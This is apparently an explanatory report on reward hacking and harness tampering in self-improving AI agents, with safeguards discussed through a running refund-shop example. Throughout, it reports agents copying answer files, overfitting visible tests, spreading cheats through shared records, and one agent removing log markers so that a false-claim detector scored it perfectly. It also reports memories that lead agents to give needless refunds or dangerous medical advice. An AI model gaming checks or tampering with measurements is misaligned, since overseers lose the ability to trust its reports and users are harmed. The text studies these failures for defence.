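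A search may also turn up no exploits because there are none or because they are too hard to find. This may have been the case in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. The control rules that helped on ALFWorld were real corrections rather than exploits, and the optimiser accepted no edits on WebShop, even though WebShop gives partial credit, which is easier to game. These searches were small, so a longer one might have found exploits.

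Wahi argues that an optimiser tends to satisfy the score instead of the real goal when it can learn the score's flaws and exploiting them is easier than achieving the goal. In the model, exploits that are harder to find make up a smaller share of the pool. Cutting their share to a tenth of its original size has the same effect as a gate that catches 90% of them.

Such a gate delays the decline but does not prevent it. Expected quality would peak at 24 candidates and turn negative at 183. In this model, the proposer learns nothing from rejected edits. In practice, a proposer that reads the reasons for each rejection may start to write edits that the gate cannot catch, which would shorten the delay.

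## When a model or a user gives the score

The refund shop can use code to check whether a customer received the right amount, but not whether a reply was clear or whether the agent gave a sound reason for refusing a claim. Those scores have to come from a model acting as judge or from the people who receive the work. Both make consistent mistakes that an optimiser can learn to exploit.

### Contract review in production

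Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report from September 2026. Over several months, Wahi ran loops that rewrote prompts against ten test suites, nine on legal and commercial documents and one on code quality.

Most of the legal suites gave each case three scores. Code checked whether the agent had correctly classified a clause as a violation, and whether the passage it quoted overlapped enough with the one a human reviewer had marked. A judge compared the agent's explanation with the reviewer's. Two contract suites relied on a judge for the whole result. In the code-quality suite, a judge rated software directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference scores.

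Wahi lists eleven kinds of failure, including agents that read saved answer files. The suites had between 9 and 100 cases, and most had fewer than 20. In the smallest, one case is worth 11 percentage points. All the agents and judges came from one model family. Each result came from a single run, although repeating an unchanged suite usually moved the result by no more than one case. The systems are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. The report is good evidence that these failures happen in real loops, but not of how common they are.

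Many of the judge's errors were in the same direction. One program repeatedly reserved memory and never released it, which would eventually crash it. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program contained passwords in its code and silently discarded errors. The judge gave it 4 and praised the error handling as defensive. When the agent flagged an illegal 36-month term in a contract, the judge failed the agent for not also flagging a stray semicolon.

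The coded check was sometimes wrong too. It required a 50% overlap between the two quoted passages, so an agent that quoted only the important sentence could fail even when a human reader considered its answer correct.

### A broken judge with a better score

Evaluation code can hide a judge's failure. In one prototype, Wahi's optimiser replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. Without the guide, the judge wrote ordinary prose and left out the rating fields. The code recorded each missing rating as a 3, the average error fell, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

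A small invented example shows why the error fell. Suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 4, 4, 5 and 5. The judge is off by 1.5 points on average. A constant rating of 3 is off by only 0.5 and matches two of the expert ratings, while the judge matches none. But only the judge rates the best program above the worst. Measuring how well the ratings rank the programs would have exposed the broken prompt. The evaluation code could also have stopped with an error when it found no rating.

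Evaluation code can also reject good work. In another of Wahi's loops, an edit changed the requested output from a single record to a list. The agent complied and classified the clauses correctly, but the scoring script was written for a single record and crashed.

### Wrong labels and stock phrases

A silent default also caused the case in which an optimiser deleted correct tax rules. The software that turned reviewers' feedback into labels looked for a particular piece of text in each record. If that text was missing, the software labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation.

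The label itself was wrong, so a more accurate judge would not have helped. The reviewers' comments contradicted some of the labels, so comparing the two before the search began could have revealed the bug.

The third failure did not involve a bug. The judge that compared explanations gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser found this without being told, and edited the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

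The original 23.1% may have been too low. Wahi describes a case where the agent and the reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement, for different but valid reasons. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase. The two percentages may also cover different numbers of cases. If they came from one of the compliance suites, which had 9 to 19 cases each, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and a score of 80.0% is impossible with 13 cases.

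New test cases would not have exposed the stock phrases, because the same judge would still have rewarded them. The classification score was more useful because it came from a separate check that the phrases could not influence. If the scores for the refund agent's explanations suddenly triple but its decisions are no more accurate, the shop should read some of the explanations before it keeps the edit.

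### Six attempts to improve a judge

Wahi also tried to correct the code-quality judge over six rounds. The table shows how often the judge's overall rating exactly matched the reference score for 54 directories.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce generosity | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on scores for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
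| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on scores for leaks in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before scores | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not increase exact matches. The last round kept the rubric's wording and only reversed the order of the judge's output. Language models write one token at a time, so a judge that gives its score first produces the number before it writes any reasons. Wahi argues that the reasons then justify the number. This could also explain why the step-by-step checks in round 4 had so little effect, since the output format still put the score first.

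The explanation is plausible, but the gain is small. Round 6 matched five more directories than round 5 and only three more than the original. Each figure comes from one run. Wahi thinks the most valuable next step is to repeat the experiment with other model families.

The reference scores are also less reliable than they look. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. Wahi tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and that model scored the other 39, so for most of the suite the experiment measured whether one model agreed with another.

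On a tuning subset, the final prompt matched the human scores for 12 of 15 directories (80%). If it matched the same 12 in the full test, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Wahi treats the drop as overfitting to the subset. The drop could also mean that the model-written labels differ from what the engineers would have chosen, and these results are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

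### Rubrics built from known outcomes

A judge's rubric can also be tested against the actual outcomes of runs. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RubricForge. Over-crediting means passing a failed run, which is a particular risk when the agent's final message sounds confident.

RubricForge starts with a generic rubric and a set of traces whose outcomes are known. A judge scores the traces, and the prompt optimiser GEPA reads the ones the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes. GEPA then rewrites the rubric to describe visible evidence of success or failure, such as an order lookup that returned nothing. The system keeps the rubric whose scores most often match the outcomes of separate validation traces. The judge then needs only the trace, which is useful when checking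 the real outcome would be slow or would mean sending a payment.

Quinn and colleagues tested the rubric on 62 runs from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for shops and airlines. The agent had failed in 52 of them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, served as both agent and judge.

| Judge | Failed runs passed (of 52) | Successful runs passed (of 10) | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 9 | 2 | 72.6% |
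| Generic rubric with four examples | 17 | 3 | 61.3% |
| RubricForge | 6 | 2 | 77.4% |
| Fail every run | 0 | 0 | 83.9% |

RubricForge over-credited 6 traces and the generic rubric 9, a reduction of a third, though the paper describes it as about half. The difference is only three traces, and a result this one-sided would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. On a second benchmark, WebShop, RubricForge passed 22 of 47 failed runs and the generic rubric passed 23.

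One of the three traces closely resembles the kettle ticket. A booking tool returned an error because the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The generic judge passed the run. RubricForge correctly failed it, but the main criterion it cited was authentication, which was not the problem. A proposer that reads such an explanation might repair the wrong thing.

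The last row of the table shows a flaw in using agreement as the target. A judge that fails everything agrees with the outcomes more often than RubricForge does, yet it is useless for choosing between agents. During the search, a rubric that failed every run would also have scored higher than the winning rubric, 22 to 20, because only 4 of the 26 validation runs had succeeded.

Quinn and colleagues count an unreadable verdict as a failure, which is safer than Wahi's default of 3. But with these data, a rubric that made every verdict unreadable would also have won the search. They reduce this risk by keeping the output format outside the text that GEPA can edit. Giving successes and failures equal weight would remove the incentive to fail everything. By that measure, RubricForge scores 54% on the test runs, the generic rubric 51% and a judge that fails everything 50%, so with this small model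 neither rubric is much better than failing everything.

The experiment also used traces from agents that had not been optimised against the new rubric. One of the rubric's criteria requires the user to confirm explicitly that the agent fulfilled the request. An optimiser might satisfy this criterion by having the refund agent press each customer to confirm before the payment arrives.

### Customer satisfaction as a score

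Customers can notice problems that a judge misses, such as advice that did not work. But they may also reward behavior that harms the business or themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents behave when their memory records which actions earned high ratings.

They wrote memories by hand for 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In the published examples, the memory lists how often each action has succeeded and records past successes and failures. The prompt defines success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100. In the customer service memory, giving a refund had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explaining the policy 2% of the time.

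When a customer asked about the exchange policy, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order at the business's expense and gave the success rates as its reason. In the medical memory, reassurance had succeeded 99% of the time and sending people to an emergency room 1%. When a user reported being shot in the chest, the same model recommended rest, steady breathing and drinking water, advice that could kill the user.

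The table shows how many responses human reviewers judged unsafe.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

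Without a memory, none of the models gave an unsafe response, so the memory caused the failures. Most models resisted the memory's influence better in finance and medicine than in customer service. Shao and colleagues suggest that obvious danger or illegality triggers the models' safety training, while an unnecessary refund does not. In a similar gunshot case, Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call emergency services. It reasoned that the low ratings for hospital visits probably came from less serious complaints.

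An agent that follows the table of success rates chooses the action

$$
\hat a=\arg\max_a\; \hat P(\text{rating}\ge 90\mid a).
$$

This formula does not include the customer's request, so the agent would choose the same action for every ticket. Calculating success rates separately for each kind of request would not be enough, because the rating leaves out what refunds cost the shop. In one stored case, a customer asked about the return policy, received a refund without asking for one, and gave a score of 99. Even an agent that predicted every rating perfectly would therefore give away refunds.

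Medical ratings have a further flaw, which Shao and colleagues call survivorship bias. Someone who needed a hospital but was told to rest may never return to leave a rating. The ratings therefore come mostly from people whose symptoms turned out to be harmless and who had good reason to resent an expensive hospital visit.

These memories were deliberately one-sided, and the prompt told the agents to pursue high ratings. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The experiment is strong evidence that an agent may follow misleading memories, but it does not show how often ordinary use would produce them.

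Telling the agents in the prompt that memories were only for reference and that they must decide independently lowered the average share of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### Shortcuts that agents learn from their own experience

Shao and colleagues also let an agent build its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers, using Qwen2.5-72B as both the agent and the customers. They tested the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when unsafe responses rose sharply. They found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings.

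This suggests that one badly rewarded decision can change how an agent treats later customers, but the evidence is limited. The rating instructions printed in the paper are for a different case, where a customer gives high scores only to a sales agent that lies about a drone. They do not explain why a simulated customer would reward a refund, so it is hard to tell how realistic the ratings were.

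*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with hand-written memories on six small open models. The models resisted the misleading memory in 20% to 40% of customer service cases and 0% to 50% of sales cases, but in at least 82% of medical cases and all financial cases. As in the earlier results, the models resisted less often when less seemed to be at stake.

Shi and colleagues also tested models after changing their weights. When an 8-billion-parameter model trained itself on tasks it had generated, its overall resistance fell from 61.0% to 34.1%. Resistance rose to 73.2% when a second model reviewed each stage of the training. A memory that is harmless with one version of a model may therefore become harmful after an update.

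An agent can also learn a shortcut from succeeding at a task, without any user ratings. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave models ten games of Wordle in a row, a memory that carried over between games, and a hidden way to find the solution. Three of the five models tested used the hidden method, often after several honest games. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Some of that persistence may come from the model's own tendencies rather than its memory.

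Even learning from legitimate work may make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, collect strategies while it fixed software bugs. Its success rate on 50 bug-fixing tasks rose from 46% to 60%. With strategies of this kind in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4% without them. The prompt without strategies was one line long, while the prompt with them was much longer and told the agent to learn from past successes. The extra text may therefore account for part of the drop.

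Adding the warning about memories raised the refusal rate to 66.9% and left the bug-fixing score at 60%. An acceptance gate that measured only bug fixes would have kept the memory with or without the warning.

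## When agents exploit tests or change the measurement

Suppose the refund shop scores its agent by comparing each payment with a list of correct amounts. If the agent can open the list, it can copy the amounts and score perfectly without checking a single order. This games the test without changing the list or the scoring code, and new tickets with a hidden list would expose it. A harness edit could reach the same score by changing the measurement itself, making the logging code write "refund correct" after every ticket. New tickets would not expose this if their results passed through the same log, and every version built on that harness would inherit the false entries.

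### Agents that copied the answers

In the early runs of Wahi's contract-review loops, agents could read the results of past evaluations, including the expected answers, because the files were still in their workspace. In one run that Wahi documents, the agent found its task ambiguous, looked through the workspace and came across the answer for the current case. Its recorded reasoning includes the line "We will output this exact string."

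Runs like this passed all 47 cases in one suite. After Wahi deleted the saved results and took away the agents' file tools, they passed 32 (68.1%). In five smaller suites, the affected runs also passed every case, while the clean runs passed between 35.3% and 88.9%. Clean runs passed 88 of the 127 cases across all six suites, so about 39 passes seem to have depended on the saved results.

The perfect scores also hid the failures that an improvement loop is meant to repair. In the weakest suite, the agent passed only 6 of 17 cases without the answers, but the original score showed no failures.

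The clean scores may be slightly too low because the agents also lost tools that had legitimate uses. In one tool-free baseline, four cases timed out because the agent was prompted to read a reference file it could no longer open. A mistake in the 47-case suite provides better evidence of copying. One case wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which made it an accidental canary, and the affected runs passed it.

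An optimiser can also cause an agent to look up saved answers. Automatic checks in Wahi's loops rejected three edits that added instructions for the agent to read files or run commands. Such an edit may be legitimate, since a contract reviewer sometimes needs a reference document, but in a workspace with old results it could let the agent find the answers.

### Code that passes only the visible tests

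Even when an agent can't access the answers, it can exploit a test that is narrower than the real task. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, researchers at the company Weco AI measured how often this happens. Their agents had 100 steps to improve existing code. At each step, the agent proposed edits, ran a public evaluation and chose which version to build on. The researchers then scored the result with a private evaluation that was closer to real use. They counted a result as reward hacking if the public score had improved and the private score had not.

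In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent had to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics chip. The public score timed the kernel alone, while the private score measured how fast a whole model trained with it. The other ten tasks came from ALE-Bench and involved problems such as scheduling and packing. Their public score used a few test instances, while the private score used the full set.

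The table shows how often each model's results met the definition. The figures come from the full version of the paper, which Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint in *SpecBench*, a larger study by the same team.

| Model | GPU kernels | Scheduling and packing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

Across all agent variants, the rates were 73.8% for kernels and 46.8% for scheduling and packing. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on one benchmark and the lowest on the other, so neither benchmark shows which model is more prone to reward hacking in general.

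The definition covers much more than cheating. Some kernels did take shortcuts, such as working only for a narrow range of input sizes. But a faster kernel can also make no difference to training because its operation takes up little of the total time. If the true effect on training is zero, the measured effect will be zero or negative about half the time through random variation, and the study will count the kernel as a hack. On ALE-Bench, the same label covers ordinary overfitting to the public instances. The rates therefore measure how often the public score was misleading, whatever the reason.

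Longer searches made the public score more misleading. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and 57.8 at step 100. This fits the simple model of selection in which real fixes become scarce while exploits remain available.

The researchers also had agents check their own work for cheating. When a review followed every improvement, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on scheduling and packing. Reviews at a random 15% of steps lowered the kernel rate to 61.5%, while reviews at 10% or 20% of steps did not help. Some of these differences are probably noise, since there is no obvious reason why only the middle setting would work.

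One task in the larger study was to write a compiler, a program that translates the C programming language into machine code. One candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later candidate contained a table of stored outputs for the visible tests, and it passed 97% of those but none of the hidden ones. The search selected the later candidate and discarded the real compiler.

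Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built parts that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests, which checked features one at a time, but only 35% of the hidden tests, which checked features in combination. Adding combination tests to the visible set reduced the gap between visible and hidden pass rates from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

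A gap can also appear under close human supervision. Claude Opus 4.6 had built another C compiler with a person guiding it, using a standard test suite. Zhao and colleagues tested the compiler and found that it compiled most valid programs correctly but also accepted many invalid ones. Nobody had cheated, but the suite contains only valid programs, so it did not test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

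### Cheating that spreads through shared records

Harness optimisers such as Meta-Harness learn from records of earlier attempts. If one of those attempts scored well by cheating, the cheat appears in the records as a success.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how coding agents respond to such records, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had a wrong expected value, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests. An honest agent could submit a correct solution or stop and report the faulty test. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

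In most experiments, agents could also open a file showing what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No record, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
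| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Agents seem to treat the system's acceptance of code partly as permission to cheat. When 68 agents working alone read one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, even though they had seen no examples of cheating. Of 68 agents working in teams with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 cheated.

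Agents can also copy a method of cheating from the record. When Vaid removed the accepted and rejected labels but kept the explanation of how acceptance worked, 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 with the labels. This may explain why rejecting a cheat gave so little protection. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but later agents could still read the code.

GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time when the record contained one accepted cheat, up from 9% without one. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

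The result most relevant to a harness loop is how much cheating carried over to new problems. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A loop that passes on short lessons may therefore spread less cheating than one that passes on complete traces. This is only a reasonable guess, because Vaid's agents solved programming problems and did not edit harnesses.

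Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, and 82% cheated if the record marked it as accepted.

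These experiments give agents an unusually strong incentive to cheat, because no honest solution could pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of them. However, cheating has spread in a similar way without being planted. In a DeepMind case study quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematics problems. They solved 37 correctly in the first 57 minutes, and then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the exploit spread through a shared knowledge library, and the grader recorded the other 34 problems as solved.

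### The agent that removed the markers

None of these agents changed the scoring. An agent that can rewrite its own harness may also be able to change the information the evaluator receives. This happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025. It rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the resulting agents.

The agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when they had not. The researchers had the system modify itself to solve this problem. They scored each new version with a detector that relied on markers in the log showing when the agent had used a tool. One version removed the markers, although the researchers had told the system not to change them. The detector then found no false claims and gave this version a perfect score. The researchers discovered this by inspecting the version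 by hand.

It is only one case, and it arose in an experiment about false claims, where such an edit was especially rewarding. But it exposes a weakness that hidden tests and locked scoring code do not fix. Even with perfect code, the detector could have given the wrong answer, because it depended on a log that the agent could edit. In the refund shop, a verifier that reads the bank's payment records would be safer than one that reads the agent's log of refunds.

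### An audit of five systems

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched for edits of this kind in published runs of five systems. They call the problem harness tampering and classify each case in two ways. The role is the part of the loop that the edit affects:

- Execution runs a version of the agent.
- Evaluation turns its output into a score.
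- Selection decides which versions to keep.
- Recording stores versions, results and decisions.
- Propagation passes material to later rounds.

The obligation is the condition that the edit breaks. The table lists all seven, with an invented edit from the refund shop for each.

| Obligation | Invented edit that breaks it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Count a ticket as solved once the agent replies | Evaluation |
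| Records match what happened | Store every score as a pass | Recording |
| Decisions follow the required procedure | Skip the second test run before accepting an edit | Selection |
| Actions stay within their permissions | Let the agent open the list of correct refunds | Execution |
| Protected files keep their contents | Replace difficult test tickets with easy ones | Evaluation |
| Results carry the right source | Pass on an old version's results as the new version's | Propagation |
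| Nothing required is missing | Leave crashed runs out of the average | Evaluation |

The researchers had no reliable labels for real edits, so they made a test set by having GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into recorded harness changes. One edit in each pair broke an obligation, and the other was a harmless edit in the same place with the same apparent purpose. They then asked several models to find the lines containing tampering.

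GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the tampering but wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits. The test cost $244 with Sol and about $8 with Luna. Wang and colleagues chose Luna to audit the real runs.

| System | What it changes | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent |
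|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agent designs | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | Agents and the process that improves them | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | Research workspaces | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | Agent workflows | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column gives the average number of findings that the final best agent had inherited or introduced. The researchers could not calculate this number for ADAS because its published files do not show which version descended from which. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations.

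The roles affected also differed between systems. Evaluation accounted for 59% of the findings in HyperAgents, and execution for 42% of those in ADAS. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% involved recording, the role the agent tampered with when it removed its markers. This breakdown is less reliable than the totals because Luna identified the correct role for only 40.2% of the planted tampering (cases it missed count as wrong).

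### How far to trust the audit

The rates in the audit are Luna's own findings. Wang and colleagues checked a sample by hand, but nobody confirmed each one. The 6.3% false-positive rate also applies to a single harmless edit, while one iteration may contain many. If an iteration has ten harmless edits and each has an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$
1-(1-0.063)^{10}\approx 0.48 .
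$$

With three edits the chance is 18%, about the rate reported for AFlow. Systems that change more code per iteration would therefore tend to have higher rates even without any tampering, which makes systems hard to compare.

There are also reasons to think that false alarms don't explain all the findings. The researchers designed the harmless edits to resemble tampering, so ordinary edits probably trigger fewer false alarms. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering and may have missed real cases too. In ADAS, the findings are spread more evenly across iterations than random errors would be. If findings occurred at random, at an average of 1.12 per iteration, about a third of iterations would have none, but only 15.4% did. Luna was probably reacting to something that recurs in ADAS's edits, though it could be a harmless pattern that Luna consistently mistook for tampering.

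Wang and colleagues define tampering by the difference between the code before and after an edit, regardless of the model's intent or whether the edited version benefits. An edit that accidentally drops a few log entries can count even if the score falls. This definition is sensible for a developer who needs accurate records, because an accidental error can mislead the next round as badly as a deliberate one. But even if every finding is correct, the 84.6% for ADAS is not a rate of cheating, or even of reward hacking.

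The persistence results have the same limits. A harmless edit that Luna misread in round five will also survive to round 100 if nobody removes it. The results still show that these loops can carry early code through dozens of rounds of selection, so any real corruption in that code would have affected many later decisions.

### A run in which reward hacking fell

Reward hacking can become less common during self-improvement, as it did in Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues' *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), another study from Weco AI. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of a research agent that improves other programs. Over eight days, it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

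The researchers compared the agents on 38 pairings of a GPU kernel with a type of model to train, none of which the system had used to choose rewrites. A pairing counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster alone but, in training, either crashed or kept less than half of that gain. The rate of reward hacking was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the final one. It was also 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

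AIDE² uses different scores for its two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent works on a task and sees only a public score. It spends a fixed budget and hands in one solution, which the system then scores on private data. The outer loop grades the agent by its average private score. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the private score of the solution that agent *a* hands in for task *t*, and *T* is the number of tasks, the grade is

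$$
g(a)=\frac{p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_T}{T}.
$$

The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it raises this grade. In the refund shop, the agent might practise on tickets with visible scores, while the shop chooses between harnesses using other tickets whose scores are hidden from the agent. An agent that exploits the visible scores gains nothing unless the hidden scores rise too. Because the budget is fixed, a rewrite also can't raise the grade simply by using a larger budget.

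The separation affected which rewrites were accepted. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had a higher public score than the current agent but failed to beat its private grade. An acceptance gate that used only the public score would have favoured them. Some of these differences were probably noise, but this is the most direct evidence that the design filtered out misleading gains.

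It is harder to tell how much reward hacking fell. The percentages imply a drop from 21 pairings to 12, which would be borderline evidence even if the pairings were independent, and they may not be, since some may share a kernel. The final agent and the one built by engineers differ by only three pairings. The rate would also fall if the final agent found fewer kernel speed-ups of any kind, since a kernel with no speed-up cannot count as a hack. The study cannot show that the separation caused the fall, because it had no matching run that selected rewrites by public score.

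One of the accepted changes might also account for some of the fall in reward hacking, though Srikanth and colleagues did not test which rewrites reduced it. With this change, the final agent reminds the model in every request for code that private data will determine the score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise.

The separation is also incomplete. The research agent never sees the private scores, but the agent that proposes the rewrites sees the grade calculated from them. Over 99 proposals, it could learn to exploit flaws in that grade. The final agent matched or beat the company's own agent on four outside benchmarks, so its gains did not come only from exploiting such flaws.

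The most surprising edit repaired the scoring. On one task, the private scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed. The final agent included a small patch that stopped one failure from crashing the rest. The researchers point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation when it might have exploited it. The patch probably made the scores more accurate, but it also means that the system's code could change how the system was scored, and the same access could have allowed a harmful edit.

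## Safeguards and how well they work

File permissions can stop an agent from rewriting its own scores, but they can't reveal whether a judge is rewarding stock phrases or whether a new rule will help with future tasks. Developers therefore add other checks, such as limits on edits, hidden tests, review by a second model and human approval. Several teams have published what these checks caught, but hardly anyone has run the same improvement process with one check removed, so how much each check helps is mostly unknown.

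### Evaluators and logs out of reach

Shah and Kathrotia recommend preventing harness tampering by keeping tests, scoring scripts and logs outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent runs. The agent should be unable to change the tests or scripts or delete old log entries. An edited harness should never have wider access to files, programs or the network than the previous version.

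An agent can copy answers even when it can't change them, so developers also have to hide them. Shah and Kathrotia report that coding agents routinely search a project's version history for the human-written fix. In their own bug-fixing experiment, they removed this history from the sandbox.

On SWE-bench, *HarnessX* blocks the agent from editing test files. Its developers examined the failed runs and found mostly incomplete fixes, not gamed tests. This is weak evidence that the block worked, because a run that successfully gamed the tests would have passed.

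Removing access can also cause legitimate tasks to fail. The four cases that timed out after Wahi removed the agents' file tools took two attempts to repair. The optimiser first added an instruction to skip file tools when they were unavailable, which fixed only two. It then moved this instruction above the one to read a reference file and stated that it took priority, after which all four passed.

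Locking an evaluator does not correct its mistakes. The edit that filled contract explanations with stock phrases touched no protected file.

### Separate jobs for separate models

If one model diagnoses a failure, writes the fix, approves it and installs it, a single bad judgement can go straight into the harness. Wahi's loop, called PROCTOR, divides the work:

| Role | Job | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
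| Critic | Explains why training cases failed | May not suggest wording for the fix |
| Proposer | Drafts an edit from that explanation | Cannot run tests or apply the edit |
| Teacher | Judges the draft against a written rubric | Cannot change the draft |
| Orchestrator | Runs tests, applies edits and keeps the records | May apply only edits that pass every check |

The first three are models with no tools. They see only the text that the Orchestrator sends them, and they start each round with no memory of earlier rounds. These restrictions keep the proposer from searching for saved answers or quietly installing its own work.

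The separation has two weak points. All the models come from one family, so the Teacher may share the proposer's blind spots. The Orchestrator is also an agent and has all the tools, so the separation depends largely on whether it follows its own rules.

### One edit from draft to acceptance

Every draft in Wahi's loop first faces four mechanical checks, which are fixed rules that need no model's opinion:

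- It may add at most one worked example.
- It may change at most two instructions, or five if the critic has called for a larger restructuring.
- It may not tell the agent to read files, search, run commands or call outside services.
- The edited prompt must still load correctly and ask for the same output format.

The size limits make it harder to memorise the training cases one rule at a time. The third check blocks one way of reaching saved answers, and the fourth prevents crashes like the one that happened after an edit changed a single record to a list.

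Suppose the refund shop used this sequence to stop its agent from promising refunds that had failed. The proposer's first draft tells the agent to open the payment log. The third check rejects the draft, and the proposer receives the reason. The next draft drops that instruction but includes an example about a broken kettle in order 1182. This draft passes the mechanical checks, but the Teacher rejects the example because it copies a training ticket.

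The proposer replaces the kettle with a general example, and the new draft goes through the mechanical checks again before the Teacher approves it. The Orchestrator then applies the edit and reruns the training tickets. Passes fall from 60 to 57 because the agent now leaves some tickets open while it waits for confirmation that never comes. The critic diagnoses the new failures, and the proposer revises the edit again. This time the agent passes 66 tickets, so the edit stays. If three attempts at any stage had failed, the Orchestrator would have restored the last good prompt.

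Let *M* be 1 if an edit passes all the mechanical checks and 0 otherwise, and let *T* be the Teacher's verdict in the same form. If *R* is the pass rate on the training cases, the loop keeps an edit that turns harness *h* into *h*′ only if

$$
M=1,\qquad T=1,\qquad R(h')\ge R(h).
$$

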